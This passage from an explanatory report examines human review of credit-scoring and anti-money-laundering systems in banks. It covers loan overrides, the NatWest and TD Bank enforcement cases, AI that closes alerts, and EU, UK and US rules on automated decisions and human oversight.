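| Approve | Reverses it and refuses the loan | Catches a risk the model missed | Adds the employee's own prejudice |
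| Approve | Agrees and makes the loan | Confirms that a sound applicant can borrow | Accepts a model that is too generous to a favoured group |
| Reject | Reverses it and makes the loan | Corrects a score based on too little data | Makes exceptions mainly for favoured applicants |

Sargeant and colleagues are most concerned about employees who reverse an approval flagged as uncertain. The employee may have information the model lacks, but may also be prejudiced or treat the flag as a reason to refuse. Groups with short or incomplete credit histories are likely to get more flags, so they would be more exposed to these reversals.

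Selective abstention has a similar problem, because it sends more people from these groups to manual review, which is slower and less consistent. It also hides a prediction that could still be useful. Sargeant and colleagues therefore consider the yellow flag easier to defend legally, but they do not know whether it leads to better decisions.

They also doubt that reversing uncertain rejections will usually help disadvantaged applicants. They cite research by Angelova and colleagues as showing that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged. But Angelova and colleagues studied judges' bail decisions, so their finding may not apply to loan officers.

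### Finding discrimination in overrides

Overrides can discriminate even when they all favour the applicant. Suppose 500 men and 500 women have the same score, just below the cut-off, and are equally likely to repay. The model recommends rejecting them all, but staff approve 60 of the men and 30 of the women. Men were twice as likely to get an exception, even if staff recorded a sensible reason for each approval.

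If the model were biased and gave men lower scores than women who were equally likely to repay, approving more men could partly correct the bias. A bank therefore needs to compare final decisions for people with similar chances of repaying, as well as the overrides. At the Peruvian bank, researchers saw the gap between men and women only by comparing many similar applicants.

Such a pattern can be hard to detect in a small sample. If staff treated men and women alike, a gap as large as 60 approvals among 500 men and 30 among 500 women would occur by chance only about once in 1,000. With 50 men and 50 women, the same rates would give six approvals and three, a difference that could easily be chance.

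Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could not check their own decisions in this way, because each made only 12 choices and saw no summary of them. Even a participant who noticed picking the man in four of six mixed pairs would have learned little, since someone with no preference would pick four or more men about a third of the time. The researchers could detect bias because they combined almost 17,000 choices.

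Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that employers monitor the decisions people make with AI, not just the model's recommendations, and ask staff to explain their overrides. They also suggest showing staff data on their own performance and biases, though they did not test whether this would make decisions fairer.

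## Bank staff who dismissed money-laundering alerts: NatWest and TD Bank

People who review money-laundering alerts also judge one case at a time and rarely find out whether they were right. Nearly all the alerts they see are false alarms, even when the monitoring system is good. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are criminal, and its system flags 90% of the criminal payments and 2% of the rest. The number of alerts is

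(0.90 × 1,000) + (0.02 × 999,000) = 900 + 19,980 = 20,880.

Only 900 of them, or 4.3%, are real. The system also misses 100 criminal payments, which no reviewer will ever see.

A reviewer who checks 20 of these alerts a day will see nothing but false alarms on about two days in five. Someone who closed every alert unread would be right 95.7% of the time. Reviewers are therefore right to expect a false alarm, but that expectation makes it easy to accept the first innocent explanation, and attention fades when real cases are so rare.

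A second alert should make a reviewer much more suspicious of a customer. If the same rates apply to customers, one in 1,000 is a launderer, and the odds are 1 to 999. An alert is 0.90 / 0.02 = 45 times as likely for a launderer as for an honest customer, so one alert raises the odds to 45 to 999, which is 4.3% again. A second, independent alert raises them to 2,025 to 999, or 67%. A reviewer who treats each alert as if it were the first will still put the chance at 4.3%. Alerts are often not independent, however, since an honest scrap dealer may trip the same cash rule every month.

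### What NatWest's staff and software noticed

The British bank NatWest first rejected Fowler Oldfield, a gold dealer in Bradford, as too risky. The relationship manager, the employee who looked after the account, resubmitted the application, and NatWest accepted the firm on the understanding that the bank would not handle its cash. The account opened in November 2011. Over the next five years Fowler Oldfield deposited about £365 million, of which £264 million was cash.

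In 2021 NatWest pleaded guilty to three offences of failing to monitor the account properly, becoming the first bank to be criminally convicted under the Money Laundering Regulations 2007. The sentencing judge, Cockerill (2021), in *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) -v- National Westminster Bank Plc*, explained what went wrong, using facts that the bank and the prosecution had agreed.

Until November 2013, money mostly entered Fowler Oldfield's account by electronic transfer and left it as cash. From that month, the company deposited cash and transferred money to gold suppliers. Its cash deposits rose from about £149,000 in November 2013 to £2.4 million in June 2014, and at the peak reached up to £1.8 million a day.

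Between November 2013 and June 2016, employees filed 11 internal reports of suspicion and the monitoring system raised 10 alerts. At the Washington cash centre, in north-east England, staff set up a team to watch the deposits. They were worried about the amounts, the large number of Scottish banknotes and a musty smell that suggested long storage. The manager of the Basingstoke cash centre told a financial crime manager that it was the most suspicious activity he had seen. The Financial Conduct Authority, which prosecuted the bank, also reported in *NatWest fined £264.8 million for anti-money laundering failures* that people had acted suspiciously while paying in cash at branches.

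Some other branches and cash centres reported nothing, including ones that took in between £12 million and £43 million. Cash sometimes arrived in bin bags that tore under the weight, and sometimes it did not fit in the safe.

The software wrongly treated cash paid in through the bank's cash centres as cheques, which carry a lower risk of laundering, and applied weaker rules or none. NatWest sometimes switched the cheque rules off, for example because they produced too many alerts. Its records of Fowler Oldfield were also wrong. The firm's risk rating dropped from high to low in December 2013, a month after the large cash deposits began, and stayed at low or medium until March 2016. The rating may have dropped because NatWest had reclassified the firm from precious metals to wholesale metals while updating its records, but the bank could not say for certain.

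Even so, a general rule that compared activity with past patterns triggered four times between August and November 2015. A rule about large cheque deposits triggered the next most often, presumably because the software had misclassified the cash as cheques.

### Why investigators closed the alerts

Most of the reports and alerts went to a new office in Borehamwood, where staff lacked experience and often left. Cockerill found that the office emphasised closing alerts within 30 days, and that many investigators put the deadline ahead of investigating thoroughly. Like paying loan officers by volume, such a target rewards staff for finishing cases whether or not their decisions are right.

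Investigators also relied too much on the relationship manager, who had accepted the firm's explanation that its business model had changed. Around August 2015, after another report, the bank asked him whether the account needed a new review. He answered that there were "no AML [anti-money laundering] concerns", and nobody checked his answer.

A manager's familiarity with the customer Fowler Oldfield did harm at NatWest, though in lending such familiarity is the best argument for human judgement. The bank's barrister told the court that the manager saw the customer frequently and may have come to trust it. Fowler Oldfield also lied to NatWest, saying that a firm of solicitors was checking the people it dealt with. Legal Futures' *Fraudsters lied about retaining Manchester solicitors to fool NatWest* reports that the solicitors had no record of this.

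The relationship manager did record a warning on 30 June 2014, when he noted a "significant" change in the business, with "significant money laundering implications". He entered it in a database that his team used but investigators could not open. The investigators asked for access in April 2015, but it is unclear whether they got it. They also did not ask for the customer's file, where the original form stated that the bank would handle no cash.

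They also considered each warning separately. In the earlier calculation, two independent alerts were enough to make laundering more likely than not. NatWest had 21 warnings, and those from staff in different towns, who had noticed different things, were probably fairly independent of each other and of the software. NatWest later required staff to escalate any account they had repeatedly decided not to report. It also trained investigators to challenge relationship managers and to stop relying on earlier closures.

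The bank sent the National Crime Agency no report about Fowler Oldfield itself until June 2016, when police told NatWest that they were investigating the firm. Cockerill based the fine on the £287.8 million that the firm had paid in during the period of the offences. She took off 40% because the bank had failed to monitor the account but had not laundered money itself. She then doubled the figure to reflect culpability, added 15%, mainly for punishment and deterrence, and took off a third for the guilty plea. In millions of pounds,

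287.8 × 0.6 × 2 × 1.15 × 2/3 = 264.8.

NatWest had earned about £400,000 in fees from the account and lost more than that on a loan to the firm. Nobody alleged that the bank had broken the rules deliberately.

### Payments that TD Bank never checked

NatWest's investigators dismissed the warnings they received, whereas TD Bank's automated system could not raise warnings about most payments because it did not monitor them. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to break the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against laundering. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true, the system left $18.3 trillion of transactions unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024, or 92% of the total.

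Senior executives at TD Bank enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", which was supposed to keep every department's budget the same from year to year. The bank added no new monitoring rules from 2014 to late 2022. In 2011 it had switched off its rules for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust and restore them, but they stayed off for 11 years. During that time, a group of companies that claimed to trade in gold and jewellery deposited $122 million in cash into one account without triggering any alerts. The Department of Justice calculated that one of the old rules would have produced about 161 alerts.

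Other rules could hardly ever trigger. One flagged personal customers whose deposits passed $10,000 within five days. The bank applied it to Zelle, a payment app, but capped customers' Zelle activity at $10,000 over 30 days.

The *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, gives more detail on how cost shaped the rules. The order states that when staff reviewed the rules for high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of false positives. TD Bank neither admitted nor denied the parts of the order that go beyond its guilty plea.

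Cutting false alarms can be sensible, but a bank has to count the criminal payments it misses as a result. Suppose the bank in the first example narrows its rules so that they flag 0.5% of honest payments instead of 2%, and 60% of criminal ones instead of 90%. Alerts fall from 20,880 to 5,595, and the share that are real more than doubles, to 10.7%, but the bank misses 400 criminal payments instead of 100. Banks can estimate how many they miss by checking a sample of payments just below the threshold. The Department of Justice found that between 2018 and 2022 TD Bank tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 rules.

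### What TD Bank's staff did with the warnings they had

Some warnings did reach staff. Da Ying Sze, whom branch staff knew as David, ran a network that moved about $474 million through the bank. He deposited cash at the counter into accounts in other people's names and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. In February 2021 one branch employee asked a colleague how this was not money laundering, and the colleague replied, "oh it 100% is."

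Branches reported some of these deposits but left many unreported. In August 2020 a manager allowed the team that received the reports to tell branches to stop reporting customers it already knew about, unless their activity changed or continued for more than 60 days. Several branch employees concluded that the bank found the activity acceptable. That year the executive in charge of US anti-laundering compliance also received regular reports that highlighted the network's purchases of bank cheques. She was the only recipient, but she did not read them carefully because she assumed that other executives were getting them too.

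Investigators also took shortcuts. FinCEN found that they closed alerts about the supposed jewellery companies when the other party's name contained a word such as "jewels", because they assumed that firms in the same trade would do business together. Such firms often do, but a launderer can choose a company's name to make it look like part of the trade.

These decisions are hard to separate from the budget. The team that told branches to stop reporting was short of staff, and in 2018 the bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. According to FinCEN, the bank's global head of anti-money laundering responded partly by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". Investigators with too little time per alert will take shortcuts whatever their training. Five branch employees committed the clearest individual wrongdoing by opening accounts for launderers, often for bribes,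 which the launderers used to move about $39 million to Colombia.

TD Bank's criminal penalty was about $1.89 billion, according to *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) from the IRS, whose investigators worked on the case. FinCEN imposed a civil penalty of $1.3 billion, and the OCC's *Fact Sheet* (2024) lists another of $450 million. The bank took back about $2 million in bonuses from its chief executive and others. Prosecutors reduced the fine by the same amount, Argentieri explained in *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*.

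### Causes and frequency

Prosecutors can obtain evidence that researchers rarely see, such as private messages between employees and the date someone switched off a rule. Enforcement cases therefore show how a failure happened better than they show which cause mattered most. If NatWest's investigators had been able to read the relationship manager's note, they might have reported Fowler Oldfield in 2014, or might have been too worried about the 30-day deadline to look.

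These cases don't show how often staff wrongly dismiss alerts, because the authorities choose cases that have gone badly wrong. Suppose two banks each close 100,000 alerts a year, and one closes 50 wrongly while the other closes 2,000. Either could miss a customer like Fowler Oldfield, and the court's account of that customer would look much the same. The cases also don't establish whether deadlines cause bad closures, since banks that have avoided prosecution may have deadlines too. A supervisor could measure how often alerts are wrongly closed by having fresh investigators review a random sample of closed alerts from several banks, with the full customer file and plenty of time.

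### Honest customers who lose accounts or payments

The opposite error is to accept a weak alert. Because there are so many false alerts, even careful reviewers can harm a lot of people. If they act on 80% of the 900 real alerts in the first example and only 5% of the 19,980 false ones, they stop 720 criminal payments and 999 honest ones.

Nobody publishes a count of honest customers who lost accounts this way, but complaints give some idea. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, received nearly 3,900 complaints from people and businesses about account closures in the year to April 2024, according to Today in the Markets. That was 44% more than the year before. The ombudsman ruled for the customer in 36% of cases, up from under 30% in the previous three years.

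A ruling for the customer does not always mean that the bank's suspicion was wrong. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5827348*, the Co-operative Bank defended its decision to block and close a man's account but admitted poor service, having wrongly told him that the account was open again. In *DRN 5936998*, Santander blocked a woman's account for checks, and she asked repeatedly for her money. The bank offered her £300 but accepted only that its service had been poor.

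GB News' *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down* quotes a critic of the banks who put closures at 317,000 in 2024, 408,000 in 2025 and 453,000 in the latest count. The critic thought it absurd that all these customers could be criminals. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, replied that banks close accounts only after extensive review. The totals cannot settle the disagreement because they do not separate out closures that followed an alert or closures that were mistakes.

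Banks have a financial reason to err towards closing accounts. Paying £300 to every one of those 453,000 customers would cost the banks about £136 million in total, roughly half of what NatWest alone paid over Fowler Oldfield. NatWest's parent group has also been in trouble over closures. In 2023 its private bank, Coutts, closed the account of the politician Nigel Farage, partly because of his politics, and the FCA later identified potential breaches in how the group decided on closures. That dispute is weak evidence about how staff handle alerts, though, because it was about the bank's opinion of a customer.

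FinCEN encourages banks to consider alternatives to closing an account, such as closer monitoring or limits on what the customer can do. These would also do less harm to an honest customer. Limits are useful even after a bank has decided to close an account. TD Bank took nearly four months on average to close accounts between 2018 and 2021, and customers it had already decided to drop moved another $5.16 billion in the meantime.

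### AI that closes alerts

Banks can also use AI to sort alerts, or to close the ones it rates as harmless before anyone looks at them. Suppose an AI closes 16,000 of the 20,880 alerts in the first example, including 90 real cases. Reviewers are left with 4,880 alerts, of which 810 are real. That is about one in six instead of one in 23, which should make it easier to stay attentive, but nobody reviews the 90 real cases the AI closed. If the AI instead leaves every alert open and attaches a reassuring score, reviewers may ask for fewer second opinions, as the retailer's fraud analysts did.

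An AI that learns from past decisions can also repeat them. Cockerill noted that NatWest's older monitoring system became less likely to flag a type of activity after investigators closed an alert about it, even by mistake. Investigators examined Fowler Oldfield 19 times between the change in its business and March 2016, and the bank never reported the firm. A model trained on those records would treat the investigations as 19 examples of harmless activity.

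Enforcement cases will probably not show for some years how well AI does this work. In December 2025 the FCA fined Nationwide, a British building society, £44 million, partly for poor transaction monitoring. Mishcon de Reya's *FCA imposes £44 million penalty on Nationwide for anti-money laundering failures* (2026) reports that the failings lasted from October 2016 to July 2021. With the same delay, a fine for failings that end in 2026 would be imposed in about 2030.

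A bank can find out sooner by putting a random sample of the alerts its AI has closed back into the reviewers' queue, unmarked. The sample has to be large because, if 90 in 16,000 alerts are real cases, a sample of 500 would contain about three on average and could easily contain none or six. A sample of 3,000 would contain about 17. Reviewers would also need enough time and access to the customer's full file, or they could close the same alerts for the same bad reasons.

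## Legal rules on human review and who is held responsible

NatWest and TD Bank broke the law because their staff and systems failed to catch criminals. A lender can also face legal trouble when no person really took part in a decision. The leading European case on this began when a lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman called OQ in court papers.

### When a score is itself a decision

The lender had received negative information about OQ from the credit bureau Schufa. OQ asked Schufa what data it held on her and told it to delete some she believed were wrong. Schufa gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden,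 which put the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Schufa argued that a score is only preparation for a decision, so Article 22 does not apply to the company that calculates it.

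In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected this defence and held that a score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

They also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not demand an explanation from Schufa, because Schufa would not have made a decision. She could demand one from the bank, but the bank generally does not know how Schufa calculates its scores. Each company could refer her to the other, and neither would have to explain the score.

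*The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), a CJEU press release on the ruling, describes credit scoring as prohibited in principle where banks give it a "determining role", but the ruling did not ban credit scores altogether. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The judges left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, though that court had already expressed serious doubts.

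In February 2025 the same court ruled, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people like OQ are entitled to an understandable account of how the company used their data to reach the result. A company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complicated formula. If it says the details are trade secrets, a court or data protection authority has to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interests.

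### Evidence that a person decided

Some lawyers read the Schufa ruling as a warning about bank staff. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that Article 22 applied to the scores despite human involvement, because the people involved followed them for almost all credit decisions. The judgment is a little narrower, since the judges ruled on the score and did not decide whether the bank's refusal was also automated. But a bank whose staff nearly always follow a low score would find it hard to argue that the score did not determine the result.

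The ruling sets no minimum override rate. Europe's data protection authorities adopted more practical guidance in 2018. Under it, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A bank would therefore want to show who reviewed the case, what they looked at beyond the score, how long they had, and that they could have approved the loan without asking for permission.

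The German adviser with the traffic light would probably fail this test on a red application, at least at banks where front-desk staff are not allowed to override a clear result, but the analyst who gets the yellow cases would probably pass.

A record of overrides is useful evidence, but it can mislead courts as well as managers. Suppose two banks each reject 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. Staff at the first bank read every file and find the 20 applicants who are good risks, while staff at the second approve 20 regular customers and never open the other files. Both banks follow the score 98% of the time, but only the first has real human review. A bank may also encourage overrides to prove that its staff are making the decisions. If most of those overrides are mistakes, the bank's decisions will get worse even though it has stronger evidence of human involvement.

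Under the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, a borrower can ask for human intervention whenever the lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if the decision was not solely automated. The borrower can get an explanation, give their own view and have the lender review the decision. The directive covers most consumer loans up to 100,000 euros, but not mortgages.

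### Credit scoring and fraud detection in the AI Act

The AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning people and not companies. The list therefore covers a model that scores a family for a mortgage, but not one like Credit2B's, which suggests how much credit to give a corporate customer.

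In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk AI. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that a ranking or a label can be a credit score, so the rules still apply if a lender replaces a number with a coloured light. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), the guidelines treat bank accounts and mortgages, but not premium credit cards, as essential services. That leaves some doubt about ordinary loans, such as those for holidays.

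The Act also does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The German interviewees described their traffic-light systems this way, so they may fall outside the AI Act while the GDPR still applies to the decisions the systems produce.

The AI Act explicitly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from its high-risk category. William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that, under the guidelines, this exception applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose. Systems for detecting money laundering are normally outside the category too, unless the bank also intends to use them to judge creditworthiness. The Act's oversight duty therefore protects people whom a model rates as bad borrowers, but usually not people whose payments a model flags as suspicious. Article 22 of the GDPR may still protect people with flagged payments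 if an automated system blocks their account, although under the GDPR's preamble, national or EU law may authorise some automated fraud monitoring.

### Article 14 and automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the design must let these people, among other things, interpret the output correctly, decide not to use the system, override or reverse its recommendations, and stop it.

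The system's provider (the company that develops it) must also enable reviewers to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first time EU law has named a cognitive bias, and they find it odd that the Act names no others. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, although the bankers in the European Commission's own discrimination experiment mostly ignored the model's advice. A reviewer who has learned only about over-reliance could become more likely to reject good recommendations.

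Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the duty falls on the wrong company. The provider has to enable awareness of automation bias, but over-reliance happens at the bank that uses the system, where it also depends on the reviewer's motivation and on how the bank organises the work. A software company can put a warning on the screen but can't give the bank's analysts more time per file. Article 26 does require the user of the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not mention automation bias. The division of duties between provider and deployer matters less when a bank builds its own credit model, because it is then both.

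The duty is also hard to enforce. To prove automation bias in a particular case, an authority would have to show that the reviewer should have decided otherwise, which is rarely possible with a refused loan. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of those harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns quality management. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can establish that the screen has an override button and that staff have attended a course, but an authority would need something like planted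 errors to learn whether staff override the system at the right time.

### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act, postponed the main duties for credit scoring by 16 months and weakened the duty to train staff. It has been in force since 27 July 2026.

| EU rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22: limits on automated decisions | In force since May 2018 |
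| Consumer credit directive: human intervention on request | National rules due to apply from 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 4: AI literacy of staff | In force since February 2025, weaker since July 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26: human oversight of credit scoring | Not in force until 2 December 2027 |

The original Article 4 required companies to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The new text requires them to "take measures to support" its development, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The measures should still take account of what staff already know and of the people the bank will use the system on. A short course with no test at the end may be enough. A stricter duty to provide courses might not have achieved much either, given how little the briefing in the American experiment helped loan staff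 use exact probabilities.

If a bank puts a credit model into service before 2 December 2027, the model is also exempt from the high-risk duties, possibly for years, until the bank significantly changes its design. The GDPR has no such exemption. Lenders refit their models regularly, and the amendment does not say whether estimating new weights from new data is a significant change. This uncertainty gives banks a reason to introduce their next model early and change it as little as possible afterwards.

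### Reasons and overrides in the United States

American federal law gives rejected borrowers a right to reasons, whether a person or an algorithm made the decision, but no general right to have a person review the application. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or explain how to get them. It may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

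Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons given for a rejection must be factors that the scoring system actually scored or, if an employee made the decision, factors that the employee actually reviewed. An analyst who overrides an approval because of a bad gut feeling therefore has no honest and specific reason to put in the letter. This makes high-side overrides harder to make on a whim. It doesn't affect low-side overrides, because the bank has no refusal to explain when it grants the loan.

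Fair-lending examiners can find discrimination by comparing which applicants staff made exceptions for. American regulators distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating similar people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact arises when a neutral policy disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. The OCC stopped examining for disparate impact in July 2025, after a presidential order that April.

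OCC examiners no longer look for disparate impact, so staff overrides can now face closer scrutiny for discrimination than models do. A model that does not use an applicant's sex but gives women lower scores is a typical disparate-impact case. If staff make exceptions more often for men than for women with the same scores, that raises suspicion of disparate treatment, which remains illegal and within the examiners' remit.

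Supervisors also watch how banks manage the models themselves. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the OCC asked for "effective challenge" of models by informed people who were independent enough to criticise them and influential enough to get them changed. These people examine the model as a whole, whereas a loan officer questions one recommendation at a time. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (September 2026) that more recent federal guidance stopped short of making rules for banks' use of AI, but that examiners already have tools they can use.

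### Named managers in the United Kingdom

The UK relaxed its rules on automated decisions in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. It now generally allows these decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, while the EU still prohibits them unless an exception applies. A UK lender that makes a significant decision automatically must tell the customer about it and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

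Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. If an employee merely confirms a score, the decision is still automated. British courts do not have to follow the Schufa ruling, which came after Brexit, but they could easily reach a similar result on this point.

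Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a bank must make named executives responsible for particular parts of its business. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can act against the responsible executive, provided it proves that he or she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

Those steps are less clear when a model makes most of the decisions. In July 2026, after members of parliament had criticised regulators, the FCA published a review of AI in retail finance (Computer Weekly, *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review*, 2026). The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) followed in October with examples of good and poor practice. Rundle (2026), a lawyer who advises on such cases, complained in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle: AI exposes senior management accountability gap* that the findings did little to clarify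 what the regulator expects.

An executive who is personally responsible for algorithmic decisions may well add a human reviewer, because it is easier to show a regulator that a reviewer exists than that the reviewer catches errors. Personal responsibility could therefore lead to the token review that data protection law is supposed to rule out.

### Two experiments on accountability

All these rules are based on the assumption that people decide more carefully when they may be held responsible for the result. Two older experiments suggest that whether they do depends on the information they have.

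In *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, Ashton (1990) asked professional auditors to predict companies' bond ratings from a few financial ratios. Some also had a decision aid, a simple and imperfect rule that suggested a rating. Ashton put some auditors under pressure by offering a financial incentive, giving them feedback on their performance or requiring them to justify their answers.

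The pressure improved performance when people worked without the aid, but the benefit disappeared or reversed when they had it. The usual explanation is that accountability can cause algorithm aversion: people who feel tested want to do better than a simple rule, so they depart from it more often, and most of them are not good enough at the task to gain by it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found a more encouraging result with students on a simulated flight task. An automated aid warned the students of events and recommended actions, but it sometimes missed an event or recommended the wrong action. The students could check it against more reliable instruments. The researchers told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which part they would have to justify.

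Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the automated aid had failed to report, and followed fewer of its wrong recommendations. Holding students accountable for other things, such as how fast they responded, did not reduce these errors. NatWest's investigators, who had a 30-day deadline, were accountable mainly for speed.

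The two results are compatible. In both experiments, accountability seems to have made people rely more on their own work and less on the machine. The students' own work was useful because they had accurate instruments to consult. The auditors had only the ratios, which the rule could use as well as they could. Underwriters who see only the model's inputs are more like the auditors, and making them more accountable could lower the quality of their decisions. However, neither experiment involved bank staff reviewing loans or payments, and an hour-long laboratory task can't closely reproduce the conditions of a career.

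### Answering for the result or for the method

A bank can hold an employee accountable for the outcome (whether the loan was repaid) or for the process (whether the employee checked the right things and had a good reason for the decision). In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a review of the psychological research, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that people think most carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain how they decided to someone who is well informed and whose opinion they don't know. If they know what that person wants to hear, they tend to say it.

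That last point is a problem for banks because staff usually know whether management wants more loans or fewer overrides. A second reviewer who sees the file but not the first decision would be a better audience than a manager with a sales target.

Judging officers by process also reduces the role of luck. An officer who verifies a customer's new contract and approves the loan has done well even if the customer falls ill and defaults. But process is easier to fake than outcomes. If the bank checks only that every file contains a written reason, officers can write reasons that the evidence doesn't support, so someone has to read a sample and compare them with the evidence. The bank still needs to look at outcomes over many cases, because an officer whose reasons always sound convincing but whose loans keep defaulting is missing something. Banks face the same choice between process and outcomes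 when they set pay, and the schemes that rewarded officers for repaid loans had side effects.

### How blame leads to both deference and refusal

Staff can also be blamed more for some errors than for others that cost the same. If a loan defaults after an officer overrode the model, the file names only that officer, whereas an officer who followed the model can say that anyone would have done the same.

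Say that an officer gets one unit of credit for each loan that is repaid, five units of blame for a default the model had approved, and 40 for a default after a low-side override. If p is the chance of repayment, approving is worthwhile for the officer on a loan that the model recommends when

p − 5(1 − p) > 0,

so when p is above 83%. On a loan that the model would reject, it is worthwhile when

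p − 40(1 − p) > 0,

so when p is above about 98%. The bank in the earlier example breaks even at 94%.

Now the model recommends approving an applicant, but the officer has information the model lacks, which lowers the chance of repayment to 85%. The officer follows the model and approves the loan, and the bank can expect to lose 450. For the next applicant, the model recommends rejection, but the officer has evidence, also missing from the model, that raises the chance of repayment to 96%. The officer again follows the model and refuses the loan, although it would earn the bank 100 on average.

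If managers punish every default equally, whatever the model recommended, officers will refuse good applicants of all kinds. In money-laundering work, where a missed criminal costs the bank far more than a wrongly closed account, an investigator with doubts is often safest acting against the customer. A bank that wants staff to judge independently has to blame them about equally for a bad override and an equally bad failure to override. This is difficult because when staff wrongly accept a model's rejection, the bank's records don't show that the applicant would have repaid.

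### Regulators who doubt the human in the loop

Some financial regulators now question whether having a person check individual cases is much of a safeguard. Alexander reported in May 2026 (*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*) that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, thought it more important for firms to retain overall accountability.

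Green (2022) made a similar argument about government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let the organisation blame the person at the end of the process. Green proposed that agencies should have to produce evidence that oversight works before they rely on it.

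The evidence from banks gives this position a good deal of support. The fraud analysts who worked with explanations became more confident but did not perform better. At TD Bank, even the most careful investigators could not have made up for the payments that the system did not monitor. A firm can also measure things that no reviewer sees, such as whether women get fewer exceptions than men with the same scores.

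But firm-wide accountability does little to protect a customer with an unusual problem. A lender might have 100,000 applicants, of whom 200 have circumstances that do not fit its form, like the couple with the severance payment. If the system gets all 200 wrong, its accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, which nobody is likely to notice in a quarterly report. The couple need someone who can read the employer's letter and change the decision, because a fine years later would not get them their loan.

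A legal article, *Better Together: Human Oversight as Means to Achieve Fairness in the European AI Act Governance*, identifies three arguments for this kind of review: a person may catch bias and errors, can be held responsible where an AI system cannot, and can take individual circumstances into account. The argument about individual circumstances is the most convincing in lending, provided the reviewer can obtain information that the model did not have. The argument about catching bias and errors depends on the reviewer being less biased than the model, and the loan officers in Peru were not. Holding the reviewer responsible is fair only if they had enough time and authority to do the job, because otherwise a junior employee takes the blame for a system that executives chose.

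Reviewing rejections on request may be a better use of staff time than reviewing all of them. If a model rejects 10,000 people, 300 of them wrongly, checking every case at 20 minutes each takes more than 3,300 hours, or 11 hours per mistake, even if the reviewer misses none. If 500 of those people ask for a review and 100 of them were wrongly rejected, checking their cases takes about 167 hours, or 1 hour and 40 minutes per mistake. These customers also bring the information the reviewer most needs, such as a payslip, a contract or an explanation.

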